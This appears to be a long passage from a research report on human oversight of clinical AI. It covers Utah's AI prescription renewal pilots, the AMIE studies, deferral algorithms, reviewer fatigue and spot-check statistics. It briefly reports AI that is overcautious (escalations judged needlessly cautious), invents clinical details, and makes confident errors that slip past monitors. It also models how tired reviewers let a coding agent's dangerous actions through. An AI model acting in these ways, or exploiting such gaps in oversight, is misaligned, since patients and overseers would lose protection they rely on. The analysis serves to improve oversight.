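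These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the high-risk rules. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

### American rules on charts and insurance denials

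American states have long regulated how physicians oversee other clinicians. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) outlines the arrangements for nurse practitioners. Some states let them practise independently, some require a written agreement with a physician, and some require continuing supervision. The agreement may include regular checks of patients' charts or prescriptions.

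Some states specify how many charts a supervising physician must review. Tennessee's rules have required physicians to review 20% of a nurse practitioner's charts every 30 days and to visit remote clinics at least that often. Missouri has required a review of 10% every 14 days.

Chart review is better at finding repeated mistakes than at protecting individual patients. Suppose a nurse practitioner sees 400 patients a month and makes the same mistake with eight of them. A random 20% sample has an 83% chance of including at least one of the eight, so a physician who recognises the mistake will probably find it within a month. But on average the sample leaves out more than six of the eight charts, and the physician reads the others after the patients have gone home. The same would be true of an AI tool under a 20% rule. An AI may repeat a mistake more consistently than a person does, which would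 make sampling more useful, but it may also repeat it in hundreds of clinics before the first review.

Laws on insurance denials are stricter about individual cases. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may deny care as medically unnecessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial personally, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. That wording seems to rule out reviews like those reported at Cigna, but an insurer could still rush its doctors, because neither law sets a minimum review time.

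These laws still let an algorithm approve claims by itself, which saves reviewers' time because insurers need doctors only for decisions that could deprive a patient of care. The work of clinical AI is harder to divide this way, because a recommendation to do nothing can be as dangerous as a recommendation to treat.

### When no qualified reviewer is on site

A clinic without a qualified reviewer can have whoever is present sign off on the AI's advice, do without the AI, send the advice to a remote expert, or let the AI act alone.

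The table compares them using invented figures. Local staff treat 70% of patients correctly without help, and the AI is right 85% of the time. A remote physician corrects half of the AI's errors and changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. An unqualified reviewer performs like the inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment, who kept about 80% of right suggestions and corrected about 20% of wrong ones.

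| Arrangement | Patients treated correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 70% |
| AI alone | 85% |
| Local sign-off that approves everything | 85% |
| Local sign-off by an unqualified reviewer who tries to judge each case | 71% |
| Remote sign-off, and every patient waits for it | 91% |
| Remote sign-off, and 15% of patients leave first and get unaided care | 88% |

In this example, rubber-stamping gives the same results as AI alone, although every case will be recorded as reviewed by a person. A conscientious reviewer without the right knowledge does worse than one who rubber-stamps. Remote sign-off is best unless more than about 28% of patients leave before the answer arrives. The ranking would change if the AI were less accurate. If it were right only 60% of the time, for example, the clinic would do better without the AI than with the AI acting alone.

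The legal scholars Kabata and Thaldar argued in 2024 that human-in-the-loop requirements are impractical where AI fills a gap in expertise. According to the literature they reviewed, the human should correct errors and bias, apply ethical judgement, explain results to the patient and take responsibility, and in medicine should be a medical expert. But developers intend some tools for places without one. Kabata and Thaldar give the examples of an app that detects oxygen deprivation at birth in rural Nigeria and software that finds malaria parasites in remote parts of India.

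Kabata and Thaldar base their alternative on the human right to science, which entitles everyone to benefit from scientific progress. States would have to certify AI tools before clinics used them and regulate them afterwards, so a public institution would provide the oversight that the rules now require from a doctor at the bedside. Kabata and Thaldar argue that this would satisfy the right to health, which covers both the quality of care and access to it.

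Certification uses experts efficiently, because one evaluation can serve thousands of clinics. But it measures a tool's average performance and cannot catch the tool's mistake with a particular patient. Nairobi's clinical officers knew which drugs Kenya lacked and what their own abbreviations meant, and a national evaluation could easily miss such details. Low-income countries may also be short of people who can test AI, in which case certification would move the shortage from clinics to the regulator.

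Another argument for keeping the requirement is fairness. If governments waive it only where doctors are scarce, poor and rural patients will get AI alone while richer patients get AI and a doctor. Governments might then feel less pressure to train and recruit clinicians. These concerns are serious, but keeping the requirement doesn't help a patient whose realistic alternative is no care. A rule could instead require state certification, a person on site who can examine the patient and stop the AI but need not be a specialist, and a remote expert for the most dangerous decisions.

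### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a gradual move from remote sign-off to an AI that mostly acts alone. In January 2026 the state made a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI interviews patients and decides whether to renew their prescriptions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and is partly a response to shortages of clinicians. The AI may not start a prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

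The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of physician review. In phase one, a physician must approve every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In phase three, physicians check only a random sample. In all three phases, the AI must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one.

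The Telehealth Resource Center's *AI in Rural Health* sets out the American Medical Association's three levels of AI autonomy. Phase one matches Level I, where nothing happens until a clinician acts. Phase three is close to Level III, where the AI starts treatment and a clinician who disagrees has to take the initiative.

Accounts differ on how many cases physicians review in Utah's AI prescription renewal pilot. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported that they review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, then check 10% of later ones. If there were ten categories, physicians would review 2,500 renewals in advance under Fortune's account, instead of 250.

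The number matters because small samples often miss rare mistakes. If the AI made a dangerous mistake in one renewal out of 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 78% in the first 250 renewals and 29% in the first 1,250. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year, so that error rate could mean dozens of dangerous renewals.

#### Early results

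Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. When the AI escalated a case for clinical reasons instead of renewing, physicians thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

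For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals. The first physician questioned about 65 of them, and about 22 remained in doubt after the second review. The 97% figure is flattering because the second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

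Utah requires more of Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric medications in a second pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's early results would fall short of that standard even at 97%. Human physicians might too, because reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board.

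That comparison is reassuring about ordinary judgement calls, but an agreement rate, like an approval rate, shows little about rare dangerous mistakes. Finding those mistakes requires examining each disagreement and learning what happened to the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic analysed its disagreements and rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible vulnerabilities, and the state did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

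Agreement between the AI and the physician also can't reveal a mistake that both make for the same reason. The physicians judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, both could approve an unsafe drug. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make the pilot conditional on access to the patient's existing health record. The slides for the medical board list better use of health records and the removal of one drug among the changes to the pilot.

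#### Objections and expansion

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. Without one, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the board, and the American College of Physicians urged it to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight.

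The state refused, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every decision. That reason is reasonable for phase one but will no longer apply once the AI issues renewals before anyone has looked at them. The board's objection is also weaker when the AI is compared with current practice rather than a perfect system, since a busy doctor may also renew a prescription without reassessing the patient. Researchers would have to compare patients' outcomes under the AI with those under ordinary renewals to settle the matter.

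Seven months into the pilot, Doctronic was still in phase one. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Utah had approved four projects, run with Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. One of the new projects lets an AI issue first-time prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case (*Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, WBAP, 2026). Utah has therefore widened what AI may prescribe before Doctronic, its first participant, can act without prior approval.

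### Reviewing an AI's consultations afterwards

Vedadi and colleagues ran a more controlled test of remote sign-off at Google. They used a version of AMIE, the company's medical chatbot, that was allowed to interview patients but not advise them. A second AI agent screened each reply and rewrote any that contained a personal diagnosis or treatment advice. After the chat, the system wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A physician later read these alongside the transcript, edited them, and either sent the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

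Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with AMIE, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three interviewers were under the same ban on giving advice. Twenty experienced physicians served as reviewers, without knowing whether a person or the AI had conducted the interview. Other physicians then graded the results, although the diagnostic accuracy figures below come from an AI grader.

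| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The reviewers helped the human clinicians more often than they helped AMIE, the AI system. They improved its diagnoses in four scenarios and made them worse in 13. This fits the pattern of wrong overrides but may also partly reflect regression to the mean, since a strong first draft has more room to get worse.

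Besides checking the diagnosis, the reviewers often added tests or recommended more urgent care, and they consistently corrected details that AMIE had invented. Their edits improved its follow-up plans but tended to weaken its choice of tests. In 43.3% of scenarios, independent graders thought the reviewers had failed to edit AMIE's message to the patient appropriately. Graders and reviewers may have had different settings in mind, because the scenarios did not specify which tests or services were available.

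Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician could handle about 1.7 times as many patients. Rural America is projected to have 42% of the physicians it needs. If the saving applied to all care, they could meet about 70% of demand. That would help but still leave a shortage, and much of medicine can't take place by text. Physicians also found the editing mentally tiring, partly because AMIE wrote long notes, so they might not keep up that pace through a whole shift.

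A remote reviewer also depends on what the interviewer asked. AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed, more than either group of clinicians did. A good clinician would not ask about all of them, but a reviewer who wanted to know about one that had been left out could only request another consultation. When interviewed, reviewers asked for ways to telephone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance.

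The experiment probably underestimates human clinicians, who had no training in this unusual way of working. All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which funded the study. The system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, and with a stronger one reviewers would presumably have even fewer diagnoses to improve.

#### Watching in real time

A study with real patients used much closer supervision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat live by video call, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, and corrected any mistakes with the patient afterwards. No physician had to stop a chat.

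With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also at relatively low risk, because staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Participants needed a computer rather than just a phone, which would exclude many people in poor areas. Live supervision makes sense for testing a new system, but it cannot relieve a shortage of experts because it uses more of their time than an ordinary visit, with one physician watching the chat and another clinician still seeing the patient.

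Vedadi and colleagues describe an Indian system that needs much less expert time. Community health workers with a few weeks of training put questions to ASHABot, a chatbot on WhatsApp. If it can't answer, the question goes to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. The system stores the reply so that they don't have to answer the same question again. But the nurse-midwives see only the questions that the chatbot flags as too hard, so a confident wrong answer may never reach them.

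### Remote pharmacists and absent supervisors

Small hospitals that cannot staff a pharmacy at night already have pharmacists elsewhere sign off on medication orders. The pharmacist reads the electronic order, checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs and test results, and releases it to the nurse. Remote review suits this work because most of the relevant facts are in the record, and a nurse there can answer questions and see if the patient reacts badly.

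An AI that checks drug doses could fit into the same arrangement fairly easily. A diagnostic AI is harder to fit in, because the reviewer may need to know how ill the patient looks or repeat part of the examination. Even with drug orders, a remote pharmacist covering ten hospitals at night may be too busy to read them properly.

Research on nurse practitioners gives some idea of what supervision achieves when supervisors rarely check the work. In *Nurse Practitioner Independence, Health Care Utilization, and Health Outcomes* (2018), Traczynski and Udalova compared American states before and after they let nurse practitioners work independently. After the change, patients had more routine check-ups, received better care, and made fewer emergency visits for conditions that primary care can manage. If occasional supervision had been preventing many serious mistakes, removing it should have made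 care worse.

An AI would not necessarily be equally safe without a supervisor. A nurse practitioner has passed examinations, can examine the patient, and can lose a licence. Nurse practitioners also decide when to phone a physician, and may do so whether or not the law requires an agreement. The comparison supports letting an AI work alone only if the AI can recognise just as reliably when a case is beyond its competence.

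### Who answers for a mistake

If a remote reviewer approves harmful advice, the patient may blame the reviewer, the reviewer's employer or the company that built the AI. In the BMJ in May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues argued that the "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Regulators adopted the idea from engineering, and it lets companies deploy AI quickly. But it makes clinicians ultimately answerable for systems whose workings they can't see, while they also have patients to care for and little time to spare.

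The argument is persuasive where the reviewer had no real chance of catching the error. Suppose one AI-approved renewal in 50,000 causes harm that costs $500,000 to compensate, or $10 per renewal on average. It makes no sense for a physician who earns $3 for a one-minute review to accept that risk. The developer can add the $10 to its price and can fix the fault for every patient at once, whereas a more careful physician protects only their own patients. Making the physician pay would therefore put the cost on the person least able to reduce it.

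The argument for holding the reviewing clinician responsible is that someone must answer to the patient. A patient usually knows who treated them but not which company's model produced the advice, and proving that software was defective can be slow and expensive. A clinician who bears no responsibility also has less reason to check the advice carefully. Vedadi and colleagues designed their system so that the reviewing physician remains accountable, partly because regulators treat diagnosis and treatment as work for licensed professionals.

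Dividing liability according to what each party could have prevented could meet both concerns. A reviewer would be liable for errors that a competent person would have caught in the time available, an employer for allowing too little time, and a developer for faults that a reasonable reviewer would miss. The Telehealth Resource Center notes that manufacturers, clinicians and employers may share liability. But courts would need evidence of how long reviewers had, what they saw and how often similar reviewers catch such errors, and few organisations measure catch rates.

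Utah has put more of the responsibility on the company. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic is fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and injured patients keep their right to sue the company. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, said that courts have not yet worked out who is liable when medical AI causes harm, mostly because they have not been asked to. In phase three, most patients will have no reviewing physician to sue, so their claims would have to focus on the company and its software.

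## Choosing which cases scarce experts should see

A physician who can spare 100 minutes a day can read 50 AI outputs at two minutes each. If the clinic's AI produces 200 a day, someone has to choose which 50 the physician reads. Computer scientists study this choice as "learning to defer", or training a system to decide which cases it handles and which go to a person. Most of their evidence comes from image-labelling experiments with simulated experts, and none comes from rural clinics.

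### From a score to a decision

The system first needs a score for how likely the AI is to be right in each case. One method, used in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), is to ask a language model the same question several times and count how many answers agree. That count is not a probability, so the system has to learn from past cases how often the model was right when, say, eight answers in ten agreed.

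Next, the system estimates how likely the expert is to be right about the same case. Under the basic rule set out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the system sends the case to the expert if the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right.

A clinic would also need to account for the harm each possible error would do and the limit on the number of reviews. For each case, it can multiply the expert's advantage over the AI by the harm an error would do to get the expected reduction in harm from a review. The expert then reviews the cases in order, starting with the largest expected reduction, until time runs out. The figures below are invented.

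| Case | AI right | Expert right | Harm of an error | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible rare genetic disease | 50% | 50% | 50 | 0 |
| Unexplained rash | 60% | 65% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Unclear chest X-ray | 70% | 90% | 10 | 2 |
| Chest pain | 95% | 98% | 100 | 3 |

A clinic with time for two expert reviews would save 0.05 if it chose the AI's least confident answers, which are the genetic disease and the rash. It would save 5 if it ranked cases by expected saving and chose the chest pain and the X-ray, even though the AI is 95% likely to be right about the chest pain.

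Deferral can do harm if the system overestimates the expert. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study of environmental AI, the AI alone was right in 92.7% of cases. Sending some cases to a simulated reviewer with 95% accuracy raised overall accuracy to 93.6%, but a reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered it to 91.3%. These results imply that the system deferred about 46% of cases and that the AI would have been right in about 93% of them, so the system was hardly picking out the AI's mistakes. But accuracy is not the only goal, since some errors do more harm than others. When the study set the cost of a missed case at 5, review slightly raised the total cost, but at 100 it reduced the total cost by 78.4%.

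The threshold should also depend on how many cases are already waiting. In Saketos's model, a case goes to an expert if the AI's chance of being right is below 1 − M/c, where c is the penalty for a wrong answer and M is the penalty for adding one more case to the queue, including the delay to later cases. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 100 minutes. If the penalty for adding a case is 5 minutes when nobody is waiting, experts get every case in which the AI is less than 95% likely to be right. If a long queue raises that penalty to 30 minutes, the cut-off drops to 70%. The researchers tested this on medical exam questions and found that accounting for the queue was essential whenever experts couldn't always finish one case before the next arrived. But they assumed the experts were always right.

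### Triage in breast screening

The strongest evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard screening, with two radiologists reading each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read the mammograms that the AI scored as low or intermediate risk, and two read those it scored as high risk (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44.2% less reading (*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*).

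Nearly all of the saving came from removing second readings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. That makes an average of about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two. The extra cancers detected are harder to attribute to triage, because the AI also gave the radiologists advice as they read.

If the AI gave a cancer a low score and the only reader missed it, the cancer might appear before the next screening, as an interval cancer. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers set out to show only that AI did not make the rate unacceptably worse. This is still good evidence that triage did not cause many cancers to be missed. But a radiologist looked at every mammogram,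 so the trial supports using AI to replace the second reader, not to screen patients at a rural clinic that may have no radiologist.

### Reviewers who tire

Most learning-to-defer systems treat an expert as equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, dropped that assumption in a system called FALCON. They describe the reviewer's accuracy w as a function of ρ, the number of cases the reviewer has handled in the session. Accuracy first rises as the reviewer warms up:

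w = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (ρ/ρ_peak)²

After ρ_peak cases it declines along an S-shaped curve:

w = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − ρ_mid)))

Accuracy falls fastest around case ρ_mid, k controls how sudden the decline is, and w_base is the accuracy of an exhausted reviewer. In one of the team's example curves, for a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to nearly 100% after five cases, falls to 85% after about 38 and levels off near 70%.

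Fatigue makes the decisions depend on each other, because giving the reviewer a case now makes later reviews less accurate. FALCON therefore bases each decision partly on how many cases the reviewer has already received that session. It learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions, earning a point for each correct answer.

The clinic or company sets a range for the share of cases that go to a person, such as 55% to 65%. If FALCON defers too often during training, a penalty on deferring grows until the share falls back into the range. If it defers too rarely, a second penalty pushes the share back up. Within those limits, FALCON can save a fresh reviewer for hard cases and avoid sending even hard cases to an exhausted one.

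Zhang's team tested FALCON on four collections of images, including slides of colon tissue. Averaged over every possible division of work between the AI and the reviewer, its accuracy was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best rival's. The advantage was larger when the simulated reviewer tired faster. On a set of everyday photographs, with every system trained on the same fatigue pattern, it was 0.8 points when the reviewer hardly tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue.

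Real reviewers might benefit less than the simulated ones, which were equally likely to make a mistake on easy and hard images. A person is more likely to fail on the hard cases that a deferral system sends them. In the simulation, every case also added the same amount of fatigue, and breaks did not help. The team tested one curve based on real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, but used it only to set a simulated reviewer's error rate. The English screening experts described earlier showed no such loss across 200 women's mammograms, so a clinic that used a published fatigue curve could take work away from people who were still reading well.

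#### Following the reviewer's recent record

Mou and colleagues' system learns how accuracy tends to change over a session instead of assuming a particular curve, and it takes the reviewer's latest known results as an input. They tested it with accuracy records from three people who had labelled photographs. In simulations, it raised accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points compared with a system that ignored time. When the researchers replayed the labellers' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although 200 answers per person were too few to confirm the smallest gain.

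Most of the benefit came from learning each person's usual pattern. Without any feedback on the reviewer's answers, the system lost at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when a reviewer got worse at an unexpected time. The system also did better than one that ignored time in a second test, on chest X-rays. In that test, however, the researchers had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

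A system that tracks a reviewer's results can measure performance only on the cases it defers to that reviewer. After a bad morning, it might stop sending cases and then have no results to show that the reviewer had recovered by the afternoon. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case just to check. They also warn that employers could use the performance records to monitor workers.

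In both sets of experiments, the person answers deferred cases instead of the AI, but a reviewer in a clinic usually sees the AI's answer first and may be swayed by it. Taking cases away from a tired reviewer also leaves the AI's answers to those cases unchecked, so a break or a second reviewer may be better when either is available.

### When less review catches more

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied the idea of a tiring reviewer to AI agents that write and run code. An AI gives each proposed action a risk score, and every action above a threshold goes to a person. The person's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

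reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

In Turan's model, a reviewer is 100% reliable for the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until it reaches 20%. If C is 25, reliability reaches 20% at the 65th review. Turan ran the model on 125 actions and looked for the escalation rate, the share of actions sent to the reviewer, that let the least danger through.

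| C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions allowed at that rate | Dangerous actions allowed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This was a simulation with no human reviewers, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. Turan had labelled 83 of the 125 test actions as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, but in ordinary use, dangerous actions would be much rarer and harder for the risk score to pick out.

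The same curve applies to the clinic's 200 daily outputs. Suppose 10 are dangerous and C is 25. If the physician reviews all 200, average reliability is about 0.38, so the physician catches about 3.8 of the 10. If the physician reviews only 50, average reliability is 0.87, but the number caught depends on how many of the 10 are among those 50.

| What the physician reviews | Dangerous outputs included | Dangerous outputs caught |
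|---|---|---|
| All 200, in random order | 10 | 3.8 |
| 50 chosen by good triage | 7 | 6.1 |
| 50 chosen at random | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| All 200, starting with the 50 chosen by triage | 10 | 6.7 |

Reviewing 50 outputs catches more dangerous ones than reviewing all 200 in random order only if triage puts at least 4.3 of the 10 dangerous outputs among the 50, about 1.7 times as many as chance would. Without triage that good, reviewing fewer outputs makes the clinic less safe, because in this model even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the dangerous outputs they see.

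If the outputs can wait, the best policy is to review them from most to least risky. But the last 150 reviews would take five hours and catch only about 0.6 more dangerous outputs. Sorting is possible only when outputs arrive in a batch, such as overnight test results. A coding agent that needs permission for its next step can't wait for the rest of the day's requests to arrive.

Triage also can't make up for a reviewer who misses most dangers even when fresh. If the physician did as badly as Anthropic's testers, catching 17% of the dangers in the first 50 outputs and 5% after that, reviewing everything would catch 0.8 of the 10 dangerous outputs and good triage would catch 1.2.

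### Confident errors

In the triage example, three dangerous outputs never reach the physician because the system rated them as low risk, so even a more alert physician wouldn't catch them. An AI that has learned an outdated dose may give it every time it is asked, so a score based on agreement between its answers would rate the mistake as very safe.

An AI can also be confident because it lacks a crucial fact. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes this concern about Doctronic's renewals in Utah. Patients taking some of the drugs on its list, such as levothyroxine for thyroid disease, need regular blood tests, but Jaiswal and colleagues wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public documents don't show whether the AI has access to the results. They noted that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

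By the end of September, physicians had found 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewers disagreed with the AI, according to data that Nonalgorithmic cites. They could find these because people were still checking the AI's decisions. In the pilot's final phase, a similar renewal would reach a physician only if the AI escalated it or a random sample included it.

Fixed rules can catch some confident errors because they apply regardless of the AI's score. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation*, Utah requires Legion Health's psychiatric system to send a case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person. But these rules also fail when the AI doesn't detect the problem.

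The system may not learn from its confident errors, either. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, an expert's answer reveals whether the AI was right, but nobody checks the cases that the AI handles alone. After a few lucky early answers, a system could therefore classify a kind of case as safe and stop collecting the evidence that could correct that mistake. Their algorithm initially treats the AI as unreliable at every confidence level and defers cases until experts have confirmed enough of its answers. This works if the AI's accuracy stays constant, as the model assumes. If a treatment guideline changed later, the AI could start making mistakes in cases that experts no longer reviewed.

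### Random spot checks

A clinic can look for confident errors by having an expert check a random sample of the outputs that triage rated as safe. If a share p of those outputs is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1% and n is 300, that chance is about 5%. So if an expert checks 300 outputs and finds no errors, the clinic can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. More generally, after n checks with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

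| Outputs checked, with no errors found | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The limit is higher if the expert finds a few problems. Legion passes its first test if physicians agree with more than 98% of 250 decisions, so it can pass with four disagreements. The true rate of disagreement could still be about 3.6%.

These limits assume that the expert notices every error in the sample. If the expert catches only a third of them, as physicians did with AI-drafted messages, 300 checks that find no errors show only that the error rate is probably below 3%. A clinic should therefore plant errors and measure how many its experts catch before it relies on the results.

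Reviewers learn almost nothing about rare catastrophes from spot checks. If one output in 10,000 would kill a patient, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including a fatal one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 checks, or 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

Spot checks also take attention away from the outputs that triage marks as risky. Suppose the physician in the earlier example starts each day with 10 random outputs from the 150 that triage set aside. Over ten working days, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of the dangerous outputs that triage missed. But the physician is then more tired when reading the 50 risky outputs, and catches about 5.2 dangerous ones a day instead of 6.1. The checks seem worth this loss at first, when nobody knows how good the triage is, and the clinic could do fewer of them later.

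#### Sampling by harm

A random sample mostly contains routine cases. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs a month, of which 200 concern dangerous decisions, such as doses of blood thinners. A random sample of 300 would include about six of them. If all six were correct, the error rate for dangerous decisions could still be as high as 39%.

Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups and samples each group separately. With the same 300 reviews, the clinic could check all 200 dangerous decisions and 100 of the 9,800 routine outputs. If it found no errors among those 100, the routine error rate would probably be below 3%. If Utah's physicians do review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines, as Nonalgorithmic also reports, the most common drugs can't take up the whole sample.

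The clinic must weight the results when it estimates the overall error rate. If the expert finds 10 errors among the 200 dangerous decisions and one among the 100 routine outputs, the raw rate is 11 in 300, or 3.7%. But scaling the one routine error in 100 up to all 9,800 routine outputs gives about 98 errors, so the best estimate for all outputs is 108 errors in 10,000, or 1.1%.

The groups should depend on how much an error could harm the patient, not on the AI's confidence, because otherwise confident errors would again get the fewest checks. Clinics can also sample by harm when they can't get a reliable confidence score from their AI. But someone has to decide in advance which decisions are dangerous, and most harmful mistakes in cases classed as routine would still go unchecked.

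### Limiting the flow of outputs

An institution can accept fewer outputs for review instead of choosing among too many. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes this for institutions such as patent offices and scientific journals, where AI lets people submit far more than reviewers can read. The institution would cap the total hours of review, for example at 100 a week, and carry unfinished work over to the next week. It would also limit how much each person may submit, and make longer or more complex submissions wait. It would estimate the work each submission requires from features that anyone can count, to avoid judging content. The European Patent Office already charges extra for each claim after the fifteenth.

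The argument for limiting the number of submissions is that hiring can't keep up with exponential growth. If the review workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by only 2.6 years. A limit slows the growth itself, although submitters may respond by putting more into each submission.

A cap protects the time for each review but doesn't stop the backlog from growing. Waiting is also hardest on applicants who are disabled or poor, or who live far away. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, *Flow-by-Flow* estimates that the full set of limits would typically delay overload by three years, and that half of all demand would still exceed capacity after ten years.

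The proposal excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the number of patients limits the number of outputs there. A clinic can still reduce the number of outputs, and it loses least by turning off those that rarely change anyone's care, such as repeated reminders. To reduce them further, it would have to withhold AI advice from some patients.

Suppose 80 patients a day come to a clinic where a remote physician can review AI advice for only 50. As in the earlier invented example, 91% of patients get the right treatment with reviewed advice, 85% with unreviewed advice and 70% without AI. If the clinic withholds AI from the other 30, about 66 of the 80 get the right treatment. If it gives them unreviewed advice, about 71 do, so withholding AI means four or five fewer patients a day get the right treatment.

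If the AI alone were right only 60% of the time, withholding it would instead help three of those 30 patients. A cap could also be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if its unreviewed mistakes were much more dangerous than the mistakes local staff make without it.

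## Handing verification to tests, proofs and other models

When a clinic sends only its riskiest AI outputs to an expert, the rest go unchecked unless there is another way to check them. A laboratory test or a proof checker can expose some errors without anyone having to judge the particular case. Where no such check exists, a second AI model can judge the output, but it may also be wrong.

### A laboratory test for tuberculosis

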